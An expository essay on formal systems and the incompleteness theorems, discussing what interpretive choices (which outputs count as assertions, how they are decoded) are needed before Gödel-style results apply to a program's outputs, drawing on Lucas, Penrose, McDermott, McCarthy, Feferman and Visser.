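# Programs and formal systems: what it takes to treat an agent's outputs as a formal theory

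## What formal systems, theories and the incompleteness theorems are

A formal system consists of a formal language, axioms and inference rules, specified exactly enough that a machine could check any proof in the system. Logicians have proved several theorems about what such systems cannot do. Kurt Gödel published the two incompleteness theorems in 1931, Alfred Tarski published a theorem on the undefinability of truth in 1933, and Martin Löb showed in 1955 which statements of its own reliability a system can prove.

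Some philosophers have used the incompleteness theorems to argue that human minds are not machines, and researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents) have applied them to programs that choose actions by searching for proofs. But the theorems are about theories, which are sets of sentences. Applying them to a program, or to something that supposedly works like one, requires getting a set of sentences from it, which takes several decisions that are easy to make without noticing.

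### Languages, proofs and theories

A formal language is a set of symbols with rules that determine which strings of them are formulas. The language of arithmetic has a constant 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", the signs +, × and =, variables, and the usual logical signs: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), → (if … then), ↔ (if and only if), ∀ (for every) and ∃ (for some). The number two is written SS0. A sentence is a formula with no free variables, meaning that ∀ or ∃ governs every variable in it. For example, "∀x (x + 0 = x)" is a sentence, but "x + 0 = x" is not, because nothing specifies what x is. A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds for the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

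An axiom is a sentence that the system allows as a starting point, and an inference rule is a rule for passing from formulas already obtained to a new one. The running example here is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order system for the natural numbers, "first-order" meaning that its variables range over numbers and not over sets of numbers. Its axioms are these, each holding for all x and y:

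- Sx = Sy → x = y
- Sx ≠ 0
- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × Sy = (x × y) + x
- induction: (φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(Sx))) → ∀x φ(x)

The induction line stands for infinitely many axioms, one for each formula φ. The theory still counts as a formal system, because a mechanical procedure can check whether a given sentence is one of these axioms.

Cheng (2020), in *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, defines a proof as a finite sequence of formulas in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theorem is the last line of a proof. Here is a derivation in PA that one plus one is two:

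1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from the axiom x + Sy = S(x + y), with S0 for x and 0 for y
2. S0 + 0 = S0, from the axiom x + 0 = x, with S0 for x
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, from lines 1 and 2, putting equals for equals

A more complete version would first state the two axioms in their general form. Someone who didn't know what the symbols meant could still check every step.

A theory is a set of sentences of a formal language that contains everything its members logically imply. The theorems of PA form a theory. So does the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, although it isn't defined by axioms. "T proves A" means that A belongs to the theory T. This can be true even if nobody has written down a proof, and if T has no system of axioms, there may not be a proof at all.

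### Listing, deciding and coding

Alan Turing and others gave "mechanical" a precise meaning in the 1930s. A procedure is mechanical if a Turing machine, in effect a computer with unlimited time and memory, can carry it out. A set is decidable if some program takes any candidate and determines in finitely many steps whether it belongs to the set. A set is computably enumerable if some program lists its members, in any order, perhaps without end.

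Whether a string of symbols is a proof in PA is decidable. The theorems of PA are therefore computably enumerable: a program can run through all finite strings, check each one, and print the last line of every proof it finds. This program doesn't decide whether a given sentence is a theorem, because a sentence it hasn't printed yet may appear later or never. No other program can decide this either if PA is consistent, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, no consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic is decidable.

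Gödel gave every formula a code number so that arithmetic could describe proofs. Suppose 0 has the number 1 and = has the number 3. Then the formula "0 = 0" can have the code 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270, and factorising 270 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way. The details of the coding hardly matter, provided that a program can convert expressions to numbers and back. "p is the code of a proof in PA of the sentence with code s" is then a relation between two numbers, and a formula of arithmetic can express it. Putting "there is a p such that" in front of that formula gives a provability predicate, a formula true of exactly the codes of PA's theorems. "PA is consistent", or Con(PA), is the sentence that no number codes a proof in PA of 0 = S0.

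A Σ1 sentence has the form "some number passes this mechanical test", and a Π1 sentence has the form "every number passes this mechanical test". In the official definition, the test is a formula whose quantifiers all have an upper bound. "This program eventually halts" is Σ1 because it means that the program has stopped after some number of steps. "PA proves A" is also Σ1. Con(PA) is Π1 because it means that every number passes the test of not coding a proof of 0 = S0 in PA.

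If a Σ1 sentence is true, a weak theory can prove it by exhibiting the number and running the test. *On Godel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (2022) calls a theory with this ability Σ1-complete. Cheng writes that truth and provability coincide for Σ1 sentences, but inferring truth from provability requires assuming that the theory proves no false Σ1 sentences, and some consistent theories do prove false ones.

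### Consistent, sound, complete

A theory is consistent if it does not prove both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. A weaker condition, Σ1-soundness, requires only that every Σ1 sentence it proves is true. A theory is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it is trivially complete.

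Soundness implies consistency, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. An example is PA with one added axiom, ¬Con(PA), the sentence "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone assumes, this axiom is false and the new theory is unsound. The new theory is still consistent, because if adding ¬Con(PA) led to a contradiction, PA alone would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem (below) rules out.

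Consider the theory formed by adding to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent. It proves that a program searching through all PA proofs for one that ends in 0 = S0 will halt, although the program never does. For each particular number, the theory also proves that the number is not the code of such a proof, because this can be checked mechanically. So it proves that some number codes such a proof while refuting 0, 1, 2 and every later candidate individually. Gödel called this ω-inconsistency. It does not produce a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the refutations. The theory also proves its own inconsistency, since any proof in PA is also a proof in PA with an extra axiom.

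A consistent theory with a little arithmetic never proves a false Π1 sentence. If a Π1 sentence is false, some number fails the test, and the theory can prove that it fails, so also proving the sentence would make the theory inconsistent. The simplest false sentences the theory can prove are Σ1 sentences, such as a claim that a program halts when it does not.

A complete theory need not be sound either. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) mentions a complete theory whose only axiom is that any two things are equal. With the same axiom in the language of arithmetic, the theory still proves or refutes every sentence, but it proves the false sentence 0 = S0. *A Simple Character String Proof of the "True but Unprovable" Version* (2014) makes the same point with a consistent, complete theory that uses the language of arithmetic to describe truth values instead of numbers.

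### The four theorems

If a theory T is consistent and computably enumerable and contains Robinson arithmetic, then T is incomplete, meaning that it neither proves nor refutes some sentence of its language. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, with an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936.

Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is PA without the induction axioms, plus one axiom saying that every number except 0 is the successor of some number. It is so weak that it cannot prove that addition is associative. T need not be written in the language of arithmetic. *Finding the limit of incompleteness I* (2019) notes that it is enough if Q can be translated into T so that the translations of Q's axioms are theorems of T, and this is how the theorem applies to set theory.

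None of the hypotheses is idle. The table takes PA to be sound.

| Theory | Consistent | Sound | Complete | Computably enumerable | Contains Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| PA + "PA is inconsistent" | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| All true sentences of arithmetic | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| All sentences of arithmetic | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Presburger arithmetic (addition without multiplication) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
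| "Any two things are equal", in the language of arithmetic | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Enumerability is perhaps the easiest hypothesis to forget. *Godel-Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non-Recursively Enumerable Theories* (2015) illustrates why it is needed with the set of all arithmetical truths, a complete theory that no program can list. The hypotheses together rule out completeness. If a consistent theory containing Q were both complete and enumerable, we could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by waiting for it or its negation to appear on the list, but no consistent theory containing Q is decidable.

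Gödel's own argument assumed more than consistency. He constructed a Π1 sentence G which T proves to be equivalent to "G is not provable in T". If T is consistent, T does not prove G, so G is true. To show that T does not refute G either, he assumed that T is ω-consistent, meaning free of the defect described above. Consistency alone is not enough for this step, because PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent and refutes its own G. Rosser found a different sentence that T neither proves nor refutes if T is consistent.

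According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "unprovable" always means unprovable in a particular system, so the theorem is misunderstood when it is taken, as it often is, to mean that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense. Adding G to T as an axiom gives G a one-line proof, but the enlarged theory has an undecided sentence of its own.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent, is computably enumerable and contains PA, then T does not prove Con(T). Con(T) must be built from a provability predicate that satisfies the "derivability conditions", three properties that a later section sets out. The standard proofs need less than PA but more than Q. There is a version for Q itself, but logicians dispute whether the sentence in question expresses consistency in so weak a theory. A different theory can prove Con(T), as ordinary set theory does for PA. T can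 also prove ¬Con(T), as the odd theory above does.

Löb's theorem has the same hypotheses, except that T need not be consistent. For any sentence A, if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T already proves A. The quoted sentence means that T does not prove A if A is false. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove this for every A, but only for the sentences it already proves. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. PA cannot prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture holds" unless PA proves the conjecture. The second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is 0 = S0, because "if T proves 0 = S0, then 0 = S0" is equivalent to Con(T).

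Tarski's theorem is about truth instead of proof, and it has two forms. The first, which involves no axioms, is that no formula in the language of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. The second concerns theories: if T is consistent and contains Q, then T's language has no formula Tr(x) such that T proves "Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A" for every sentence A of that language, where ⌜A⌝ is the numeral for A's code. The proof of the second form does not use enumerability, so it also covers theories that no program can list. Provability in PA is definable in arithmetic and arithmetical truth is not, so the two cannot coincide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel first found incompleteness this way, then worked to remove the notion of truth from his proof because many philosophers around him distrusted that notion.

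Except in the form of Tarski's theorem that concerns only arithmetical truth, every hypothesis above is a condition on a theory: that it is consistent, that a program can list it, that it contains a certain amount of arithmetic, or that a suitable formula describes its proofs. A program by itself is neither consistent nor inconsistent, because it only changes states and emits symbols. Before these theorems can apply to a program, someone must specify how its outputs define a theory.

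## How a program differs from a formal system

"The formal system" of a program can mean the state rules that determine the machine's next state, the set of strings the program emits, or a theory of whatever those strings describe, such as numbers or the shape of the earth. Every program has state rules and emits a set of strings, even if the set is empty, but there is a theory only when somebody reads the strings as sentences.

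### A program that contradicts itself

The computer scientist Drew McDermott distinguished programs from deductive systems in a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, a 1994 book in which the physicist Roger Penrose argues that no computer could have human mathematical understanding. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, points out that AI researchers are interested in "formal state-transition systems", meaning computers and programs, and do not need a deductive system whose theorems are exactly some mathematician's conclusions. His example is a program that takes any sentence P as input and prints "P and not-P".

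One can write this program's state rules as a formal system, which McDermott calls S. Suppose each formula of S has the form "at step t, the machine is in state s", where a state includes everything in memory and everything printed so far. An axiom gives the state at step 0. The only inference rule goes from the state at one step to the state that the instructions produce at the next. If the input is "The earth is flat", a derivation in S looks like this:

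1. At step 0, the memory holds "The earth is flat" and the page is blank.
2. At step 1, the memory holds "The earth is flat and not-the earth is flat" and the page is blank.
3. At step 2, the page holds "The earth is flat and not-the earth is flat".

A real machine would take many smaller steps, but the derivation would have the same form. S is consistent because it never puts the computer in two distinct states at the same time. We could even add this restriction as an axiom, and everything S proves would still be true of the machine. The contradiction in line 3 appears only inside quotation marks, so the line describes what is on the page, not the earth.

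Every deterministic program has consistent state rules for the same reason, so their consistency is no evidence at all about what the program prints.

Without an interpretation, the strings neither agree nor conflict with each other. A user could read "P and not-P" as a list of two possible answers, in which case it would not be an assertion. But if the strings are English assertions, each one is a contradiction, and no consistent theory contains any of them.

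McDermott claims that, in general, there need not be any consistent or sound system that licenses a computer's steps from input to output. His program is an example. Suppose a theory C proves "if P, then P and not-P" for every P. That conditional is logically equivalent to not-P. If P is "the earth is flat", C proves that the earth is not flat. If P is "the earth is not flat", C proves that it is flat. So C is inconsistent, although the program runs without trouble.

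McDermott then changes the program so that it answers "False" to "The earth is flat", "True" to "The earth is not flat", and still "P and not-P" to everything else. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so any theory that contains the program's other outputs also contains "The earth is flat". Yet the program never endorses that sentence. McDermott concludes that an inconsistency on one issue doesn't commit a computer to inconsistency on all issues, any more than it commits a person. This is plainly right about what the program prints. Whether it is also right about the program's theory depends on whether we choose to include the logical consequences of the outputs in that theory, or only the outputs themselves.

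McDermott raised this distinction against Penrose, but Penrose may not have overlooked it. In his reply to his reviewers, Penrose (1996) explains that he constructs his formal systems only from a robot's specially marked assertions that particular computations never halt. He is selecting some of the robot's outputs, not using its state rules. But he still needs the resulting theory to be sound, and definite state rules don't guarantee that.

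Even "the state rules" can be ambiguous. McCarthy (1990), AI researcher John McCarthy's draft review of an earlier Penrose book, warns against confusing a computer's capabilities with its program's. A time-shared computer runs several programs at once, and they may have quite different capabilities. The hardware's rules govern all of them together. If one program prints theorems of PA and another prints their negations, anyone who wants to treat the output as a theory has to specify which program's output they mean.

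### The case for identifying machines with formal systems

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines, and for this he needed machines to fall under the theorem. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, calls a machine "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a definite, finite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions.
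2. We can therefore represent all of them by symbols on paper. The initial assumptions become axioms and the types of operation become rules of inference.
3. For each operation that the machine performs, we write formulas for the situation before and after it, and note which rule it used.
4. The resulting sequence is a formal proof, because each line is an axiom or comes from earlier lines by a rule.
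5. So the conclusions that the machine can "produce as being true" correspond to the theorems of the system on paper.

The first four steps are fine and apply to any program. They also allow for some randomness, since Lucas asks only what a machine can do, not what it must do. But the formulas in step 3 represent situations of the machine, so the first four steps produce a system like McDermott's S. Step 5 is instead about the arithmetical statements that the machine puts forward as true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* makes the same transition in its summary, first pairing symbols with states of the machine and then concluding that the machine's arithmetical claims correspond to theorems.

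Lucas can treat the record of his machine's operations as a proof in arithmetic because he is describing a machine "built to produce theorems about arithmetic". It starts from arithmetical formulas and applies valid rules to them, so its situations consist of formulas that it has already derived. He also requires that any random choices be between operations that cannot lead to inconsistency, which makes sense only if the operations are already steps from one mathematical statement to another. A program that plays chess or answers "P and not-P" is just as definite a machine, but the record of its operations is a proof only about its own states.

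Gödel offers a better argument than Lucas's for identifying programs with formal systems. His 1931 proof concerned a particular system, and extending the result to all formal systems required a general definition of "formal". Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, reports that it did not become plausible to Gödel until late 1935 that his results held for every formal system. In a 1963 note, Gödel credited Turing's work with a "precise and unquestionably adequate definition" of a formal system. A year later he went further and wrote that a formal system "can simply be defined to be any mechanical procedure for producing formulas". He added that every formal system in this sense has a counterpart in the usual sense with the same provable formulas, and vice versa.

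This usage has persisted. Raatikainen, a critic of Lucas, describes mechanism as the view that the mind is in some sense equivalent to "a finite computing machine or a formalized theory". The logician Solomon Feferman also accepted the equivalence. His *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, a 1995 review of the same book that McDermott reviewed, states that "every theorem-generating machine can be recast as a formal system and vice-versa". His later paper *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought* shows how to convert each into the other.

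We can turn a formal system into a machine by writing the proof search described earlier as a function f on code numbers. If n is the code of a proof in the system, f(n) is the code of the proof's last line. Otherwise, f(n) is the code of some theorem fixed in advance, so that f has a value for every n. The values f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on are exactly the codes of the system's theorems, with many repetitions.

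To turn a machine into a formal system, start with a machine that computes some function f, and choose a formal language L. List f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and delete every number that is not the code of a sentence of L. A program can do this, so the sentences that remain are computably enumerable. Now add everything that they logically imply. Feferman observes that the result is the set of theorems of a suitable formal system. (Showing that such a system has a decidable set of axioms takes a further trick, which belongs with the discussion of deductive closure.)

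The second construction works for any machine, so it needs to be used with care. Suppose a program adds up invoices and prints 270. In the coding from the earlier example, 270 is the code of "0 = 0", so the construction counts this output as a theorem of arithmetic. In another coding, the same number might stand for a falsehood or for no sentence at all. If a program prints chess moves in a notation that contains no sentences of L, the construction deletes all of its output and leaves only the logical truths of L. For McDermott's first program, with an L that can express its outputs, the construction gives the inconsistent theory that contains every sentence. These results are all mathematically correct, but each depends on someone choosing a language and a coding and deciding to treat the surviving outputs as assertions. The machine's instructions don't determine any of these choices.

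The two constructions are also less symmetrical than "vice versa" suggests. If we start with a theory such as PA, make a machine that lists its theorems, and then turn the machine back into a theory, we get PA again, because the deletion step removes nothing and the list already contains all the consequences of its sentences. But suppose we start with a machine that prints only the sentence "0 = 0 and not 0 = 0". That sentence is a contradiction, so the machine's theory contains every sentence of L. A machine made from that theory prints all of them, while the original printed just one.

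### Two senses of "formal system", and what the recasting loses

Gödel's broad definition resembles one that the logician Stephen Kleene used in 1943 to prove a very general incompleteness theorem. According to Feferman, Kleene's main condition on a formal system is that its "provable formulas" are computably enumerable. A "formula" here can be any object that we can code, such as a pair of numbers. The previous section used "formal system" in the narrower sense of logic, in which a machine must be able to check each axiom and each step of a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also requires this.

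| | Formal system in the general sense | Formal system in the logical sense |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | any objects that a program can handle, such as pairs of numbers | expressions built with ¬, ∧, →, ∀, ∃ and the symbols of the language |
| Provable formulas | any computably enumerable set of them | whatever decidable rules yield from decidable axioms |
| Negation | may be absent | present |
| Test of correctness | sound for a stated predicate | consistent, or sound for stated sentences |
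| Arithmetic needed for incompleteness | none inside the system | Q, or something that can translate Q |

A formal system in the general sense can be called right or wrong only relative to some outside standard. Suppose the pair (q, n) means that the program with code q never halts on input n. The system is sound for this predicate if every pair it "proves" is one where the program never halts, and complete if it proves all such pairs. The system may have no way to express that a program does halt, in which case it can prove false statements but not contradictory ones.

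So a program becomes a formal system in the general sense as soon as we treat its outputs as the "provable formulas". This alone doesn't give us PA, any logic, or a reason to think the outputs are true of anything.

Recasting a program as a formal system also discards the order and timing of its outputs and their connection to its inputs. A program that prints a proof of a theorem today and one that prints it in a million years can have the same theory. McDermott's revised program prints "False" when its input is "The earth is flat", but the word "False" alone doesn't refer to the earth. To keep the meaning of the reply, we would have to record the input along with the output or replace "False" with the sentence "The earth is not flat".

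Feferman thinks the equivalence gives a misleading picture of how theorems are found. A machine for a formal system can start with a statement and run through all proofs one by one, looking for one that ends in that statement. He thinks it would be "ridiculous" to suppose that mathematicians work this way. They use heuristic reasoning and insight to arrive at a proof, and only then could a machine check it. Two mathematicians, or two programs, could therefore arrive at the same theorems in very different ways. I would add that a theorem about the set of results doesn't restrict how a program searches for them.

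### The Turing-Kleene theorem

Kleene's theorem can be stated equivalently in terms of machines alone. Number all the programs that take a single number as input, and let program q be the one numbered q. Let A be a machine that takes a pair of numbers (q, n), and suppose that A halts on (q, n) only when program q never halts on input n. Then there is a number k such that program k never halts on input k, but A does not halt on (k, k). The diagonal argument behind this result goes back to Turing, and Penrose bases his case against computational accounts of mathematical understanding on it.

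The proof is short:

1. Write a program D that, on input n, runs A on the pair (n, n) and halts if A does.
2. D is a program that takes a single number, so it has a code. Call the code k.
3. Program k therefore halts on n exactly when A halts on (n, n). This holds for every n.
4. Put k for n. Program k halts on k exactly when A halts on (k, k).
5. Suppose A halts on (k, k). By step 4, program k halts on k. But A halts on a pair only when the program in question never halts, so program k never halts on k. This is a contradiction.
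6. So A does not halt on (k, k), and by step 4 program k never halts on k.

For example, assume that a program can stop only by reaching a halt instruction. Let A inspect program q, halt if it contains no halt instruction, and otherwise loop forever. A meets the hypothesis, since a program without a halt instruction never stops. D does the same inspection on program n, so D itself contains a halt instruction, which it uses when the inspection finds none. Given its own code k, D finds that instruction and loops forever. A also loops forever on (k, k), so it fails to detect that D never stops on k. We could patch A to halt on (k, k) as well, but the patched machine gives rise to a new D with a new code, and it fails on that case too.

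Kleene's version follows from the machine version. For any program that lists pairs, we can build a machine that halts on (q, n) when that pair appears on the list. If the list is sound, meaning it contains only pairs for which program q never halts on n, the machine meets the hypothesis, so the list omits at least one such pair. Conversely, the pairs on which A halts can serve as the "provable formulas" of a system in the general sense.

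The result also applies to PA. Let A search PA's proofs for one that ends in the sentence "program q never halts on n", and halt if it finds one. That sentence is Π1, and a consistent theory that includes a little arithmetic proves no false Π1 sentences. So if PA is consistent, A meets the hypothesis, and there is a true sentence of this form that PA does not prove. This is only the first half of Gödel's first theorem, because it leaves open whether PA refutes the sentence. That question doesn't arise for a bare list of pairs.

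The theorem becomes an incompleteness result only if A's halting on (q, n) counts as the claim that program q never halts on n. McDermott notes that having A signal this by halting is an assumption made "for technical reasons."

Another machine, U, simulates program q on input n and halts if the simulation does. If U's halting means "program q halts on n", U is sound and complete, because it halts in every case where that claim is true and in no others. If U's halting means "program q never halts on n", every claim it makes is false, even though its instructions are the same. Running forever also needs an interpretation. In the theorem, it counts as making no claim, so A's failure to halt on (k, k) is an omission. If running forever meant "program q halts on n", A would be making a false claim about (k, k).

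This is about as small as an interpretation can be, with one kind of output and one kind of claim. The proof is clean because the interpretation needs no logical connectives or added consequences.

### Programs that use several systems

McCarthy thought the debate started from too narrow a picture of what programs do. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, posted in September 2006 to FOM, a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, McCarthy (2006) wrote that people who imagine a computer doing mathematics tend to imagine a program that proves theorems in one fixed system, such as Peano arithmetic (PA). But a program can also treat PA as an object. It can list PA's axioms and prove Gödel's theorems about PA. If it accepts PA as true, it can also exhibit a true sentence that the PA-only program will never prove. In his 1990 draft, he wrote that forming a Gödel sentence from a proof rule takes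 one line in the programming language LISP. In another review of Penrose, *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, McCarthy (1995) held that reasoning about theories is no different in principle from reasoning about other objects.

The 2006 message includes an imaginary conversation in which Penrose asks a program for its logical system, so that he can name a true sentence it can't prove. The program asks for his system instead. Penrose says he doesn't use a fixed one, and the program answers that it can use any system he likes, although it mostly uses a variant of standard set theory. It will also accept extensions of arithmetic by "self-confidence principles", such as the statement that the system so far is consistent. Turing had studied sequences of such extensions in the 1930s, in which each logic is more complete than the one before and a further logic combines them all. When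 Penrose objects that no program can list all the stages to which one might extend the process, McCarthy's program replies that it will use the extended theory if Penrose supplies the extension and the confidence in it.

Lindauer (2006), replying under the same title, objected that mechanism is supposed to be a scientific hypothesis of the form "Formalism X is the formalism of person P", so the mechanist must specify a particular algorithm. Without one, he argued, the hypothesis is like proposing that human DNA has a particular structure but that nobody can ever say which. Lucas had also required the mechanist, in 1961, to specify a definite model and stick to it. Lindauer also doubted that any actual computer could use "any system you like", because different computers have different limitations.

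McCarthy (2006) answered three days later that he had meant PA, set theory, their extensions and other definite logical systems, and had not been talking about imitating a specific person. He was right about those systems. Universal computers differ only in memory and speed, and one with enough of both can list the theorems of any formal system it is given a description of.

McCarthy's larger point is also right, as far as it goes. A program that can run PA doesn't thereby have PA as its theory. It could also derive "PA is inconsistent" in the theory from the previous section that has that sentence as an axiom, without asserting that PA is inconsistent. A program should keep using a system separate from asserting its theorems, because some of the systems it could run are inconsistent, and if it asserted the theorems of every system it ran, it would end up asserting everything.

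But McCarthy's program doesn't escape incompleteness by using many systems, because it is still one program. To treat its output as a theory, we fix its inputs and a rule that picks out the sentences it asserts on its own account, as opposed to those it merely derives in someone else's system. If a program can apply that rule, the asserted sentences are computably enumerable, and the recasting turns them into a single theory. The first incompleteness theorem applies to that theory if it is consistent and contains Q. The theory needn't be PA, or any of the systems in the program's library. If the program asserts PA's Gödel sentence because it accepts that PA is consistent, then its own theory already goes beyond PA, and there is a different sentence that this theory can't prove.

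The inputs matter here because of the deal with Penrose. One visitor might vouch for PA plus "PA is consistent" and another for PA plus "PA is inconsistent". If the program believed both, combining its assertions from the two conversations would give an inconsistent theory, even if each conversation was consistent. If it asserted only that its conclusions follow if the visitor's system is right, the combined assertions could all be true.

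Lindauer is therefore right that a definite claim about a whole machine must refer to something definite. His demand for the algorithm is harder to justify, since a person could have good evidence that some algorithm underlies an ability before being able to write it down. He also moves between "formalism" and "algorithm" as if supplying one meant supplying the other. George Boolos, in a passage that Feferman quotes, noted that calling the mind representable by a Turing machine leaves "entirely open just how it is so represented". The same gap remains even when we have a program's complete listing. The listing determines every line the program will print for a given input, but someone still has to specify which of those lines count as assertions.

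## Deciding which outputs are assertions and which sentences they are

Someone has to choose which of a program's outputs to read, and whether to read each one as an assertion, a question, a supposition or a joke. They then have to translate each assertion into a formal language. Bad choices at either step can assign almost any theory to almost any program.

### The designated tape

The logician Visser (2020), in *Meeting on Neutral Ground*, imagines someone who has the complete instructions of a Turing machine and wants to know which sentences it enumerates. The instructions don't settle this, because a Turing machine writes and erases symbols on its tapes, and much of what it writes may be scratch work. Visser therefore stipulates that the machine writes sentences of arithmetic one after another on a designated tape, and that only what is on that tape counts.

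The designated tape fixes the channel (where assertions appear) but not their force (what a speaker does with a sentence, such as asserting it, supposing it or asking whether it is true). Visser adds that we must view the sentences on the tape as "enumerated as true", and not as jokes or supposed falsehoods. Suppose the machine writes the theorems of PA on its tape. If we read them as truths, its theory is PA. If we read them as falsehoods, its theory contains the negation of every theorem, including the negation of 0 = 0, and is therefore inconsistent.

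A claim about "all machines" is then a claim about Turing programs "enriched by an interpretation of what they are doing", as Visser puts it, so it covers pairs of a program and an interpretation. He warns that this makes such claims harder to assess. Turing machines are precisely defined and we could list them all, but nobody has a comparable survey of what people might take a machine to be doing.

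Visser thinks the interpretation comes from the community in which people use the machine. A calculator that adds 537, 858 and 97 doesn't understand numbers or intend to follow rules. Yet if it displays anything but 1492, we say it malfunctioned, because people designed it to calculate and use it for that. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something or having an aim, and Visser calls the calculator's intentionality "derived". He leaves open whether a machine could have intentionality of its own.

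To apply a theorem, a logician need only stipulate a rule for reading the tape and stick to it, even if nobody uses the machine that way. But the result then holds only under that rule. Anyone who wants to show what a calculator or a theorem-proving program actually asserts also needs evidence that the rule fits how the machine works or what people use it for.

### A six-line log

Suppose a program that looks for prime numbers prints the following:

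1. 17 is prime
2. next I check 21
3. suppose 21 is prime
4. 21 is prime
5. 21 = 3 × 7
6. correction: 21 is not prime

Here are three rules for reading it.

| Rule | Lines that count | Output set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any arithmetical sentence in a line is an assertion, whatever words precede it | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 17 is prime; 21 is prime; 21 = 3 × 7; 21 is not prime | contradictory |
| A line is an assertion if it consists of an arithmetical sentence and nothing else | 1, 4, 5 | 17 is prime; 21 is prime; 21 = 3 × 7 | contradictory once we add some arithmetic |
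| "Suppose" opens a supposition, "correction" closes it and introduces an assertion, and nothing in between counts | 1, 6 | 17 is prime; 21 is not prime | consistent, and true |

The middle rule gives an odd result, because "21 is prime" and "21 = 3 × 7" don't contradict each other by logic alone. Logic doesn't rule out that 7 = 1. They do contradict each other in PA, and even in Robinson arithmetic, so whether this output set is inconsistent depends on which axioms we add to it.

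The log doesn't determine which rule is right, since two different programs could print it. In one program, line 4 restates the supposition so that line 5 can refute it, and the last rule in the table fits. In the other, a faulty primality test produces line 4, and the program prints line 6 because a second test gives the correct result. Line 4 is then an assertion that the program later withdraws, which needs separate treatment. We could read the source code to find out which program we have. Without it, we could look at what else the program does with 21. If it puts 21 on a list of primes before printing line 6, line 4 was probably more than a supposition.

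Line 2 may well be a true report about the program, but it is not arithmetic. It belongs in a theory of the program's steps, like the one that described McDermott's machine.

### A program that counts

Once we know which lines are assertions, we still have to translate them. "21 is prime" might become the sentence

21 ≠ 1 ∧ ∀x ∀y (x × y = 21 → (x ≠ 1 → y = 1)),

where 21 and 1 stand for the official numerals. This is the natural choice, but not the only possible one. Some mathematicians work with the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. There, 17 is not prime, because it equals (4 + i)(4 − i). A program that prints "17 is prime" is right under one translation and wrong under the other.

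A decoder is a rule that turns a program's outputs into sentences. With no restrictions on the decoder, it can supply all of the resulting theory's content. An example is a program that prints 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. The table assumes that PA is sound.

| What the decoder does with the number n | Theory of the counting program |
|---|---|
| gives the nth theorem of PA, in the order in which a proof search finds them | PA |
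| gives the nth theorem of PA + "PA is inconsistent" | PA + "PA is inconsistent", which is consistent but unsound |
| gives the sentence whose code number is n, and skips n if there is none | all sentences of arithmetic, which is inconsistent |
| gives the nth true sentence of arithmetic | all true sentences of arithmetic, which is sound and complete |

So does the counting program assert that PA is inconsistent? Nothing in the program answers this. It prints the same numbers in every row.

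The decoder supplies the mathematics. To find the thousandth theorem of PA, it has to search through proofs until it has found a thousand theorems. The program contributes only the number 1000, which the decoder could have reached by counting.

Logicians have run into a similar problem with Gödel's code numbers. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018) describes "deviant" numberings that make the theorem fail. In one of them, the theorems of a theory T have even codes and the sentence 0 = S0 has an odd code. The formula "x is even" then works as a provability predicate and satisfies the usual derivability conditions. T can prove that the code of 0 = S0 is odd, which under this predicate means that 0 = S0 is "not provable", so T seems to prove its own consistency.

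To give theorems of T even codes and other sentences odd codes, someone must already have sorted the theorems from the other sentences. If T is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, no program could assign these codes, because it could then decide whether a sentence is a theorem by checking whether its code is even. *On the Invariance* avoids this by allowing only "acceptable" numberings, and Cheng reports that the second incompleteness theorem holds for all of these. Some less artificial numberings are also deviant, even though they let arithmetic describe a large part of the syntax correctly.

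### Constraints on the decoder

Suppose a program prints every sentence of arithmetic, true or false, and whenever someone points out a false one, its defender says it was a joke, not an assertion. On this reading the program never asserts anything false, but only because the defender keeps adjusting the interpretation. We should therefore fix the decoder, including its rules about force, before looking at the outputs, and use the same decoder for every program we want to compare.

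The defender could state the rule in advance: a sentence is a joke if and only if it is false. The program's theory would then be the set of all arithmetical truths. Since no program can list that set, no program can apply this rule. The decoder should be computable, so that the asserted sentences stay computably enumerable. Otherwise the first incompleteness theorem may not apply to the theory, even though the agent is an ordinary program.

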